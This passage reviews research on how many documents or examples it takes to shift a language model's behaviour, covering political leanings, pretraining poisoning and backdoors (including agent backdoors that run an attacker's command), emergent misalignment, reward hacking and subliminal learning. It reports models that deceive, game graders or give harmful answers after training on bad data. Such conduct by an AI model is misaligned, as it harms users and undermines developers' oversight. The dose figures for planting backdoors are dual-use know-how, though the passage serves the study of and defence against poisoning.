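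When a language model judged the answers, the gap was larger in the bigger models. The Chinese answer won 69% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet and 88% for Claude Opus. It won 73% for GPT-3.5 and 84% for GPT-4o. The fifth study found the same tendency with questions that real users had asked ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites.

The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. In countries with little press freedom, models were more favourable to the government in the national language than in English. In the freest countries, models showed little difference between the two languages or were slightly more critical in the national language. The pattern held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for the comparison, and in a later repeat with newer models.

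These audits make it more likely that the effect exists outside the laboratory, but they don't show how it changes with the amount of text. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of this text the models were trained on, and a press-freedom score is a poor substitute for that figure. People in a country with a censored press may also write more favourably about their government for other reasons, including fear. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each study's results have other possible explanations and base their conclusion on all six studies together.

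### An earlier experiment with smaller shifts

An older study suggests that political leanings are harder to change. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining two early language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six text collections of similar size. There was one collection of news and one of Reddit posts for each political leaning (left, center and right). They then scored the models' responses to the 62 statements of the political compass test, which places people on a social and an economic scale, each from −10 to 10.

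Partisan text generally moved the models toward its own side, but mostly by small amounts. The big exception was RoBERTa, whose social score went from 2.97 on the conservative side to 3.03 on the liberal side after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Feng and colleagues suspected that the other shifts were small because the models had been trained on too little partisan text. When they trained RoBERTa with more text and more passes over it, the scores changed somewhat but did not approach the extremes.

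This conflicts with the Chinese result less than it seems to. The compass test measures the size of a shift on a fixed scale, while the win rate counts even slight changes. RoBERTa and GPT-2 had also already learned from plenty of English political writing, which would compete with the new text, whereas Llama 2 had seen little Chinese. In terms of the counting learner, m was large for RoBERTa and GPT-2 and small for Llama 2.

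The compass test may also miss real changes. For RoBERTa, Feng and colleagues turned the probabilities of agreeing and disagreeing words into one of four answers, so a shift that didn't change the answer left the score unchanged. When they trained the partisan versions to detect hate speech, the left-leaning ones were generally better at spotting hatred of Black and LGBTQ+ people, and the right-leaning ones were slightly better at spotting hatred of white people. Most of these gaps were a few points or less.

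### Further pretraining as a stand-in for a full run

Both political experiments trained an already pretrained model on the added text, which takes far less compute than pretraining a new model for each amount of text. The same text would probably have a different effect if it were included in a full pretraining run, but it is not obvious whether the effect would be larger or smaller.

One reason to expect an overestimate is that the added text comes last. Suppose a simple learner gives answer A 10% of the time. Each relevant document moves that rate a thousandth of the way towards the answer in the document. After k documents in a row that all give A, the rate is

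p = 1 − 0.9 × 0.999^k

Now give the learner 1,000 such documents in three different ways. The other relevant documents give A 10% of the time.

| Where the 1,000 documents go | Average rate of answer A at the end |
|---|---|
| Evenly among 99,000 others | 10.9% |
| All together at the end | 67% |
| All together, followed by 3,000 others | 12.8% |

The dose is the same in every row. These numbers are invented, and a real network doesn't forget this neatly, but they show how much an experiment can exaggerate the effect of added text by measuring the model straight afterward. Waight and colleagues raise this concern about their own result. A related earlier finding is that when benchmark questions leak into training data, their effect can fade as training continues. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which combined many pretraining experiments in a single run, set out to replicate that finding,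 among others.

In the scripted-news stage, the model also trained only on scripted examples, whereas scripted documents made up 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. But the corpus held about 3.1 million matching documents, nearly 500 times as many as the 6,400 examples that produced the 80% result. Whether the experiment used far too much scripted text or far too little therefore depends on whether share or count matters.

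There are other reasons to expect an underestimate. A finished model has already formed its main features, and 33 million tokens may be too few to reorganise them. Li and colleagues attribute the benefit they found to how their models learned to represent toxicity over a whole pretraining run. An experiment that added a little 4chan text at the end might show toxicity rising but not becoming easier to remove. The timing experiment by Tice and colleagues tentatively suggested that the effects of early text may also last longer through post-training.

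Post-training doesn't always erase the effect of text added at the end of pretraining, however. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models that were trained on different text at the end of pretraining and then went through the same post-training. On one set of unsafe prompts, a measure of how far refusals had eroded was 51 after 500 million tokens of ordinary web text and 36 after the same amount of safety text. A single pass over the 219 million distinct tokens of safety text gave 35, so repeating them added nothing on that test. On two other sets of prompts, the single pass did almost as well as the full 500 million tokens.

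Further pretraining is therefore better at showing that a kind of text can change a disposition, and at ranking kinds of text by their effect, than at forecasting the dose a full run would need. To forecast that dose, researchers could follow the design of the 4chan experiment and pretrain small models from scratch, varying the share of scripted news in the data. Testing six doses with two seeds each, in runs of the same size as that experiment's, would again take about 2,300 H100 hours. Adding the same text early in some runs and late in others would measure the error that comes from putting it last.

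## Poisoning studies: number of documents or share of the corpus

The 4chan and state-media experiments could not separate the effect of the number of added documents from that of their share of the corpus. Security researchers have come closer, because they want to know how much text an attacker would have to plant in a model's training data, an attack they call poisoning.

Poisoning experiments produce good data on dose because their outcomes are clear. Most of them plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is in the prompt. An unpoisoned model almost never shows the behaviour, so even a weak effect stands out, and researchers can often test for it without any post-training. Researchers also look for the smallest dose that works, since an attacker would want to plant as little text as possible. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*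 (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) lists this relation between dose and effect as one of the standard measures of an attack, called "efficiency".

But a backdoor is very different from a general disposition, which should show up across many kinds of prompt. Fendley and colleagues also note that almost all attacks insert or replace text rather than delete it, so this research provides little evidence about what happens when a developer filters text out.

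### Early doses as shares

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Planted text made up 0.1% of the corpus, or about 100 million tokens. They trained separate models for four behaviours. Three needed a trigger: writing gibberish, repeating the prompt back, and complying with harmful requests. The fourth, which needed no trigger, was to favour one product over a rival or get certain factual comparisons wrong.

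All the models then went through supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. Three of the four behaviours survived, and some models still wrote gibberish whenever a prompt contained the trigger. Compliance with harmful requests did not survive. The trigger still changed those models' answers, but often made them incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to learn such a complicated pattern.

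The study tested smaller doses only for the gibberish attack, the easiest of the four. The effect was clear from 0.001% of the corpus upwards, and 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. But every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% was always a million tokens, and the results can't show whether the share or the number of poisoned tokens matters.

### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues separated the number of poisoned documents from their share of the corpus by training larger models on more text. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each corpus to train the model to write gibberish after a trigger. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They used three seeds for each of the 24 combinations of model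 size, amount of text and number of planted documents, for a total of 72 models.

To measure the effect, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down. No model learned the backdoor reliably from 100 planted documents, but models of every size did from 250, with perplexity rising by more than 200. The largest model had trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, so it would have needed roughly 5,400 planted documents to match the share that 250 made up of the smallest model's data.

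Measurements taken during training narrow down the threshold. Anthropic, which took part in the study, published charts showing that the two largest models had almost no effect until they had seen 100 to 150 planted documents, after which the effect climbed steeply. In the 600-million-parameter model, the climb started somewhere between 150 and 250 documents, and with 250 documents in total the final effect was only about half as large as in the larger models. So the larger models needed slightly fewer planted documents, even though they trained on more clean text, and the runs with 100 documents may have fallen just short of the threshold.

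The climb looks sharper than it is because perplexity is the exponential of the loss. If perplexity goes from 25 to 400, the loss has risen halfway when perplexity reaches 100, which is a fifth of the way up the chart. Still, the scale doesn't easily explain the long flat stretch before the climb, so the result is reasonable evidence of a real threshold.

A larger model's ability to learn rarer facts could cancel out the dilution, so a constant count doesn't by itself prove that share is irrelevant. The runs with half and double the usual text are the best test because they change the corpus size while the model stays the same size. If share mattered, a fourfold increase in clean text would require four times as many planted documents. In the 600-million-parameter model, the effect began within the same range of about 150 to 250 documents at all three corpus sizes. That range is too narrow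 for a fourfold increase, though it leaves room for a weak dependence on corpus size.

It is less clear whether the constant is a number of documents or a number of tokens, because neither study varied the length of its documents. At 1,680 tokens per document, the threshold lies between 168,000 and 420,000 tokens, which fits the earlier result that 100,000 tokens had no clear effect and a million did. A threshold in documents fits less well, because the earlier documents were much shorter and even the 100,000-token dose probably contained 250 or more of them. However, the earlier models had also gone through post-training, which might explain why that dose had no clear effect.

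### What changes the number needed

Souly and colleagues looked for other factors in experiments that needed less compute. They took a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family, resumed its pretraining from the halfway point, and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Across these runs, planted samples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data, or roughly 300 to 15,000 samples in total. When they plotted the success rate against the number of planted samples the model had trained on so far, all the runs fell on about the same curve. A model with a lower share of planted samples took longer to reach a given number of them, and trained on more clean text on the way, but its success rate at that point was about the same.

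The amount of clean text a model had trained on before the planted text made no clear difference either. Souly and colleagues started from three Pythia checkpoints that had trained on about 70, 150 and 300 billion tokens, and held the learning rate (the size of each training step) constant. All three learned the backdoor after about four parameter updates, each using a batch made up entirely of planted samples.

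Each of those batches held 1,024 samples, so the model needed about 4,000 samples, far more than the 250 documents in the main experiment. The low learning rate probably explains some of the difference, and the behaviour was also different. But even with other settings held fixed, packing more planted samples into each batch raised the number needed. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on the planted text. If they are right, a thousand documents spread through training should have more effect than the same thousand in a single batch.

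Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers taught GPT-3.5 the same switch to German with 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. In each case, 50 to 90 planted examples were enough for a success rate above 80%. With 1,000 examples in total, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number needed from 20 to 90, so the learning rate mattered far more than a hundredfold increase in clean data. An automated search for a formula that fits the GPT-3.5 results produced

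success rate = (2 / n)^(0.9^k)

where n is the total number of examples and k the number of planted ones. With k at zero, the success rate is 2/n, which is close to nothing. Each planted example shrinks the exponent by a tenth, and as the exponent approaches zero the success rate approaches 100%. Solving for k gives

k = log( log(n / 2) / log(1 / success rate) ) / log(1 / 0.9)

so the number needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises it by about 17%, whereas a fixed share would raise it a hundredfold. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit almost as well, so this one is a good summary of the range they tested and a poor guide beyond it.

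Clean data weakens a backdoor much more when it comes after the planted examples. When all the planted examples came at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 later clean examples brought the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero, but mixing the same number in with the planted examples made little difference. In the Pythia model, the backdoor faded slowly over a few billion tokens of further clean pretraining, at a rate that depended on how the planted samples had been arranged.

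The number of poisoned documents needed might not stay constant in very large corpora, because the model could forget most of one document before it trains on the next. If 250 documents are spread evenly over 260 billion tokens, one appears about every billion tokens. Over 22 trillion tokens, one would appear every 88 billion, a far longer gap than the stretches of clean training in the Pythia experiment, and 250 might no longer be enough.

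Training directly against the behaviour removed it fastest. Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5 models that had learned the switch to German from 90 or 180 planted examples and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the success rate to below 30%. In the Pythia model, 2,000 brought it close to zero. The gibberish in the earlier study may have survived post-training because nothing in that training specifically targeted it.

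### A harder behaviour

Producing gibberish and switching languages are simple behaviours to learn. When Anthropic published the 250-document result, it said the pattern might not hold for more complex behaviours, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about agents that steal data.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more realistic attack. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and then trained them to operate a computer through typed commands. They planted text in the pretraining data that was meant to make the finished agent run an attacker's command when it encountered a trigger. Post-training included reinforcement learning and used no planted text.

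Hu and colleagues let the agent try each test prompt 32 times and counted a success if it produced the command at least once. They compared three doses in the 4-billion-parameter model. At 0.1% of the corpus, the attack succeeded on 20% of prompts (about 4% of individual attempts). At 0.01% it succeeded on 0.8% of prompts, and at 0.0005% on 1.4%. The last two rates are probably above zero, since the agent never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger. A dose of 250 documents had no effect on any of the models they tried it on.

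The extra post-training can't fully explain why this behaviour needed so much more text. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models trained on about a million poisoned tokens, in a corpus the same size as the agent's, still produced gibberish after fine-tuning and preference optimisation. Ten times as many poisoned tokens gave the agent a success rate of only 0.8%, and the rate was already that low after supervised fine-tuning. A more likely reason is that the agent's behaviour is harder to learn. Almost any nonsense counts as gibberish, but the agent had to produce one exact command where it would normally use a different one.

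A harder behaviour could need 100,000 documents, and that number could still be the same for every corpus size. Testing this requires keeping the number of documents that teach the behaviour fixed while the corpus grows, as Hu and colleagues did in some of their additional runs.

| Model | Corpus (tokens) | Planted documents | Share | Prompts on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
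| 1.7B | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4B | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 1.7B | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 4.0% |
| 4B | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

*All figures are for the same type of trigger. The 4.0% is an average over three seeds, and the other rows are single runs.*

Neither the number of documents nor their share of the corpus explains these results. The same 50,000 documents gave a success rate of about 21% in one model and less than 1% in the other two. The 1.7-billion-parameter model did worse with ten times as many documents and four times the share. Chance differences between runs probably caused much of this variation. At the 0.1% dose, success rates in the three runs of the largest model ranged from 3.8% to 20%, and the dose comparison used the highest. With a different type of trigger, the same model averaged 92.7%.

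A more complex behaviour can need far more than 250 documents. It is still unknown whether the number needed stays constant as the corpus grows, and finding out will require training runs with several random seeds at each dose.

### From a trigger to a value

Even if 250 documents were enough to plant any simple backdoor, regardless of corpus size, it wouldn't follow that the same number could change a model's politics or make it less honest.

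The clean text in these experiments diluted the planted documents but did not contradict them. Frequency matching therefore predicts that a backdoor takes a constant number of documents, while a political leaning takes more in a larger corpus because there is more opposing text. In the fine-tuning experiments, mixing tens of thousands of irrelevant examples in with the planted ones barely weakened the switch to German, but a hundred examples of the opposite behaviour removed most of it.

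Clean text may even help a backdoor. The model has to learn that the trigger changes its behaviour and that nothing else does, and clean text teaches the second part. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found cases in fine-tuning where adding clean examples without the trigger made the planted behaviour much stronger. Clean text can't help in this way with a value that is supposed to apply everywhere, because no text lies outside that value's scope.

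A small number of documents could also shift a value because larger models can learn more from each document, as in the shipping experiments of Baines and colleagues. If this applies to values in general, it could offset some of the dilution as models and corpora grow together. But a larger model also learns more from each document that supports an opposing value. The pretraining text in the shipping experiments contained no such documents, because nobody had written about the shipping world's charter before.

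It may also take less text to start shifting a model's values than to start creating a backdoor. The model has to learn the link between a trigger and gibberish from scratch, which may be why the first hundred documents do so little. Most models can already write from a conservative or a liberal point of view, so the first few documents could shift the balance between them. But even without a threshold, if 100,000 documents favor the opposite view, frequency matching predicts that 250 would move the model by only about a quarter of a percentage point, too little for most tests to detect.

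The most convincing argument that the number of documents needed stays constant as the corpus grows is that many dispositions people care about are narrower than they sound. A developer mostly wants to know how its own model will behave as an assistant, rather than how characters in general behave. Pretraining text in which an AI assistant speaks for itself is rare. If the model treats such text as a separate context, its own name or the chat format could work much like a trigger, and a modest number of documents could have a large effect in a corpus of any size. The effect would be smaller if stories about robots also influence how the model behaves as an assistant.

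The untriggered behaviour studied by Zhang and colleagues falls somewhere between a backdoor and a broad value. They planted preferences on 50 pairs of products, such as HP over Epson printers, and false answers on 50 factual comparisons, such as Mont Blanc over Everest for height. They used 100 million tokens for the 100 comparisons, or about a million each. After post-training, the models still leaned towards the planted answers in both groups. So a model can learn a preference that needs no trigger, even one that conflicts with facts elsewhere in the corpus.

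A million tokens is a lot of text for one comparison, though. Few web pages compare two printer brands directly, and few state that Everest is taller than Mont Blanc, so there may have been more planted text than other text on the exact question. Zhang and colleagues tested only one amount of planted text and one corpus size, so their results again can't separate the effect of the number of documents from the effect of their share of the corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* later varied the amount for three product pairs of the same kind and found gradual shifts.

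Researchers could test directly whether competing text, rather than corpus size, dilutes a value. They would add 2,500 documents in favour of a contested value to a corpus of 10 billion tokens that already contains 10,000 documents against it. They would then repeat the experiment with 100 billion tokens, once with 10,000 opposing documents and once with 100,000. Frequency matching predicts that the model would express the added value 20% of the time with 10,000 opposing documents in either corpus, and 2.4% of the time with 100,000. If the rate fell just as far in the larger corpus with only 10,000 opposing documents, then irrelevant text would dilute a value too, and it would be a mistake to infer from the backdoor results that it doesn't.

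Until someone runs that experiment, the constant document count is best read only as evidence that the amount of irrelevant text matters little when the added documents are spread throughout training. The number of documents is the better guide for a claim about an obscure company or a newly named model, because almost nothing else in the corpus is relevant. For political leanings or attitudes to honesty, a forecast should start from the added text's share of all the text on that subject, which is much harder to measure than its share of the whole corpus.

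## Fine-tuning on mixtures of good and bad examples

Pretraining is so expensive that researchers rarely hold the bad text fixed and vary the clean text. Fine-tuning takes a few thousand examples instead of billions of tokens, so they can try a dozen mixtures and train on each with several random seeds.

### Emergent misalignment

Most of this work studies emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly. Betley, Tan and colleagues described it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions selected after the fact but 6% on 48 chosen in advance.

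According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, researchers have since reported the effect with 41 datasets, including datasets of bad legal and financial advice. The paper's benchmark uses only datasets with at least 4,000 examples, so that a weak result is less likely to be due to too little training data.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested smaller amounts of bad data in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples and varied how many were bad. With subtly wrong health advice, misalignment appeared once 25% of the examples (1,500) were bad. With insecure code, it appeared at 75% (4,500). Because the total was fixed, the number and share of bad examples rose together, so the results don't separate their effects.

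They also examined the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, which separates them into many features. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. In both domains, this feature was already clearly more active when 5% of the examples were bad, although the misalignment score was still 0%.

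A gap like that can arise even if the underlying disposition changes linearly. Suppose a model gives a misaligned answer whenever some internal quantity exceeds a fixed threshold. The quantity varies from answer to answer, and without bad examples its average is four standard deviations below the threshold. Each additional 25 percentage points of bad data raises the average by one standard deviation.

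| Share of bad examples | Distance from average to the line | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.8 | 0.007% |
| 25% | 3 | 0.13% |
| 50% | 2 | 2.3% |
| 75% | 1 | 16% |
| 100% | 0 | 50% |

A tester who samples 1,000 answers would expect to see no misaligned ones when 5% of the fine-tuning examples are bad, about one at 25% and about 23 at 50%. As with any small test, the tester could report a threshold that doesn't exist.

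Increased activity in the feature can reveal problems that the main test misses, although it isn't itself misbehaviour and might never have led to any at that dose. Wang and colleagues found the feature more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, which scored 0% on the main test but was more deceptive on other tests. They had identified the feature by studying models they already knew were misaligned. A developer who didn't know what to look for would have a harder time choosing among the autoencoder's 2.1 million features.

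### How the test changes the threshold

The wording of a test can matter even more than its size. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with harmless chat in proportions from 0% to 100%, with at least three seeds per mixture. On ordinary questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in every mixture up to 90% insecure code. When the same questions came with an instruction to answer inside a template that looked like Python code, the rate was 22% for models trained on 20% insecure code and 25% for those trained on 90%. The threshold therefore seems to be above 90% if measured with ordinary questions, even though the rate with the template has almost levelled off by 20%. Some misalignment appeared in models trained on only 5% insecure code.

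On some questions, including one that offered to grant the model a wish, misalignment under the coding instruction peaked at a middle dose and then fell, which the average did not show. This pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, given the results from six seeds at each of three key doses.

Cues other than format can also trigger misaligned answers. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The resulting GPT-4o model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

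Misalignment may be harder to undo than tests with ordinary prompts suggest. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their insecure-code model on correct code, and 35 steps of four examples each cut its misalignment score on such prompts to 0.1%. Correct health advice worked nearly as well. But Dubiński and colleagues trained similar models on up to 10,000 examples of harmless chat, and the models still misbehaved when a prompt contained coding cues.

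Thresholds from small tests are especially doubtful. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, mixed bad medical advice into ordinary instruction data. They conclude that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model became clearly more deceptive with 2% bad data, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model needed about 30%. The Llama model's deception rate was 25.7% with no bad data, 30.6% with 30%, and 26.7% with 50%. The test had 180 scenarios, so the 95% margin of error on a difference between two such rates is about 9 points, and the data don't establish either threshold. The effect was larger in a separate test of honesty under pressure, where the Qwen model scored a quarter lower after fine-tuning with 1% bad data than before fine-tuning.

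Harmless fine-tuning also produces some apparent misalignment, so a small dose of bad examples can seem to have an effect when it has none. *Position* (2026) reports that 5.9% of coherent answers met a common definition of emergent misalignment after training on harmless aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% did after training on harmless scatological ones. An earlier study of insecure code found 4.0%. A low-dose model therefore needs a comparison model trained on the same amount of harmless data of the same kind.

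### Training loss as a measure of the dose

Two models trained on the same examples can learn very different amounts from them. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code for a single pass and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. They tested the models at intervals during training, which gives a rough response curve for each run.

Misalignment usually appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task after 8 of its 40 steps, or about 1,000 examples, and was not yet detectably misaligned. By the end it was the most misaligned model in the comparison. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Only two models, both very large, became misaligned with both random seeds.

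Schreiber and Goldstein also cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and barely affected performance on the coding task. But early stopping failed for models trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, on average when they were 39% of the way to learning the task. Bad medical advice is much closer than insecure code to the test's questions about harm, so the models may have partly learned this behavior directly rather than generalizing to new subjects.

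Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, relate misalignment to the training loss on the bad examples. Working mostly with Qwen models of 32 billion parameters, they found that in most cases

misalignment ≈ A − B × log(training loss)

where A and B are constants for a given model, dataset and test. Each halving of the loss adds about the same amount of misalignment, so a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 matters as much as one from 2 to 1. This may help explain the late onset, because the loss can still fall by a large proportion after the model has nearly mastered the task.

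They also looked for a training schedule that fitted the bad examples equally well but did less harm, with little success. On 320 questions about harmful behaviour, no run with a lower loss scored more than about 2 points out of 100 higher than a run with a higher loss. The correlation between loss and alignment score was 0.84 on those questions, but only 0.51 on 200 general ones. These schedule tests used one model and one dataset of risky financial advice, so loss may predict misalignment less well elsewhere. Still, studies that report only the share of bad examples omit much of what determines the result.

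### When clean examples make the effect stronger

In the experiments so far, clean data weakened the effect of bad data or limited where it appeared. But Clarke and colleagues found cases in which a trait barely showed until they added clean data.

Researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept only plain lists of integers, so the training examples contained no German words. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists. A model trained on another model's outputs can pick up the other model's traits even when the data has no visible connection to them. This effect, called subliminal learning, generally requires both to start from the same model.

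The copy never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. A new copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

The extra training steps that came with the larger dataset don't explain the result. Training on the original 5,000 lists for just as long still produced no German, and training on 100,000 of Michael's lists without clean data produced at most 4%. The effect was even stronger in a small Gemma model, which went from 0% to 98.7%.

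Clarke and colleagues fixed the total at 30,000 lists and varied the share that came from the German-speaking teacher. The rate was zero at the lowest and highest shares and peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists came from the teacher. In a second set of runs, the rate at a 30% share was only 36.7%, and the peak came at a 35% share, so the rise and fall are better established than the height or position of the peak.

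The effect also appears without hidden signals in number lists. Clarke and colleagues trained models to name birds, using names from a nineteenth-century book. The training examples gave Michael only obsolete names and gave other users names still in use. After training on 600 obsolete examples alone, Qwen3-8B sounded like someone from the nineteenth century in 8.1% of its answers to Michael's general questions. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised this to 71.9%. However, the judge model marked answers too leniently. A person checked 220 answers it had marked as nineteenth-century, all from Gemma models, and found only 55.5% convincing.

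In the most worrying case, the bad examples showed reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task properly) under a system prompt that asked the model only to pass the grading script. Developers sometimes add such prompts, called inoculation prompts, so that the model associates the bad behaviour with the request and behaves well without it. The clean examples were normal answers under an ordinary assistant prompt.

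Each training set had 970 examples. When all of them were bad, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to general questions 6.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% were bad, the rate was 15.7% under the inoculation prompt and 4.5% under the ordinary prompt. Testing only the all-bad set would therefore have made the bad examples seem almost harmless.

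The mixture also needs enough bad data. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 of Michael's lists had no effect, 500 had some, and 1,500 raised the rate of German answers to 70%. The minimum of about 500 applies to batches of 128 examples, which contained 0.64 of Michael's lists on average. With 500 of Michael's lists and batches of 64 or fewer, the model never answered in German. That limit may be specific to weak signals like these, since Souly and colleagues' backdoors formed in pretraining with about one planted document per billion tokens.

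### A regression explanation

Clarke and colleagues suggest that clean examples help the model learn which feature of the prompt goes with the trait. All the bad examples contain both the task, continuing a list of numbers, and the trigger, the name Michael, so either could go with the trait. The clean examples contain the same task without the trait, so the trait must go with the trigger.

They put this into a regression model. Let t be the part of the trait that the learner attributes to the task and g the part it attributes to the trigger, on a scale where the full trait is 1. With n bad examples and m clean ones, the learner minimises

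n(1 − t − g)² + q × m × t² + a × t² + c × g²

The first term is the error on the bad examples, which show the full trait and contain both features. The second is the error on the clean examples, which contain only the task. The parameter q measures how closely the clean task matches the bad one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The last two terms penalise changes to the original model. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c because the task takes up most of the prompt and a name is a small detail, so tying the trait to the task takes less change than tying it to the name.

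The clean examples and the a term do the same job, which is to discourage the learner from attributing the trait to the task. At the minimum the slopes are zero, so

(a + qm) × t = c × g = n(1 − t − g)

and solving for g gives

g = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + qm))

An ordinary chat prompt that mentions Michael contains the trigger but no number list, so the trait appears with strength g. The table uses q = 1 and Clarke and colleagues' illustrative constants, a = 50 and c = 1,500.

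| Bad examples | Clean examples | Strength g | Measured German answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 3% | 0% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 3% | 0% |
| 9,000 | 21,000 | 81% | 59% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 76% | 72% |
| 1,500 | 100,000 | 50% | 70% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 25% | 18% |
| 400 | 100,000 | 21% | 0% |

The last two columns measure different things, so only their general pattern is comparable. The formula correctly predicts almost no effect without clean data, a large effect with it, and a ceiling set by the number of bad examples. It doesn't predict the sudden drop between 500 and 400. For a fixed total and q = 1, it also predicts a peak at a 50% share instead of 30% or 35%. This mismatch is weak evidence against the formula because the predicted curve is so flat near the top.

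The formula implies two conditions, and Clarke and colleagues confirmed both. The prompts must contain a trigger, because without one g has nothing to describe. When they removed the names from every prompt, German answers fell to 0% in all nine settings they tried. The clean examples must also resemble the bad ones. When they replaced all the clean lists with general instruction data, the rate was 0%, as the formula predicts for q = 0. The reward-hacking case was less strict, since general instructions still raised misalignment to 9.7%, though closely matched answers raised it more.

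The formula also wrongly predicts that bad examples alone have almost no effect, however many there are. Training on 200,000 of Michael's lists without any clean data made the Gemma model answer in German every time. The formula leaves out the choice of optimiser (the rule that turns errors into parameter changes), which also affected the results.

Traits without a trigger can behave differently. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice with no trigger, and 19% to 25% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Diluting this data with 30,000 ordinary instruction examples brought the rate down to between 3% and 6%, about the same as in the original model. When the same bad advice came with a trigger prompt, the model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers about half the time with the trigger and almost never without it. The regression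 assumes that ordinary chat doesn't resemble the training task, which is true of number lists but much less true of advice. That may be why the bad advice had a broad effect even without clean data.

### From fine-tuning to pretraining

The doses in these experiments do not translate directly into pretraining doses. Fine-tuning often adjusts only a small add-on to the network, and the result depends heavily on the learning rate, as the GPT-4o experiment showed. The shares of bad examples are also far higher than the share of synthetic text in Tice and colleagues' main pretraining runs. Even the 5% that activated the toxic persona is about five times that share.

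Repetition also makes the counts misleading. Clarke and colleagues trained their models on the number lists ten times over, so the minimum of 500 examples meant about 5,000 exposures. Repeating examples seems to have worked about as well as using the same number of different ones. One pass over 50,000 of Michael's lists and a million clean ones gave a rate of 84%, compared with 72% and 77% in two sets of runs that made ten passes over a tenth as much data. For a model that trains on its corpus only once, 5,000 different documents would therefore be a closer equivalent than 500.

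Fine-tuning also starts from a model that has already learned to play many characters, and Wang and colleagues think that bad examples strengthen one of them. Pretraining has to teach the model these characters first, which could take more text.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) used a small model and an artificial language to test how pretraining affects later fine-tuning. Each task had two valid answers, one of which they arbitrarily labelled misaligned. They varied the share of misaligned answers in the pretraining data from 32.5% to 100%, trained the model to give the aligned answer, and then fine-tuned it on misaligned answers in one narrow area. On the hardest task, the spread of misaligned answers to other areas rose from about 7% to 15% as their pretraining share grew. On the easiest, it stayed between 15% and 18%. The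 effect of the same fine-tuning can therefore depend on the starting model, though symbols with no moral content only distantly resemble values.

Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, but their explanation implies that the effect of bad text there would depend on whether it has a distinctive mark, such as the style of one website. If it does, the clean text that a web corpus contains on most subjects could teach the model to misbehave only where that mark appears, and a general test would miss the misbehavior. Hostile stories about AI scattered over thousands of sites share no such mark, so clean text should dilute their effect. Researchers could check this by pretraining two models on the same stories, with a common source label in one corpus and ordinary, varied sources in the other.

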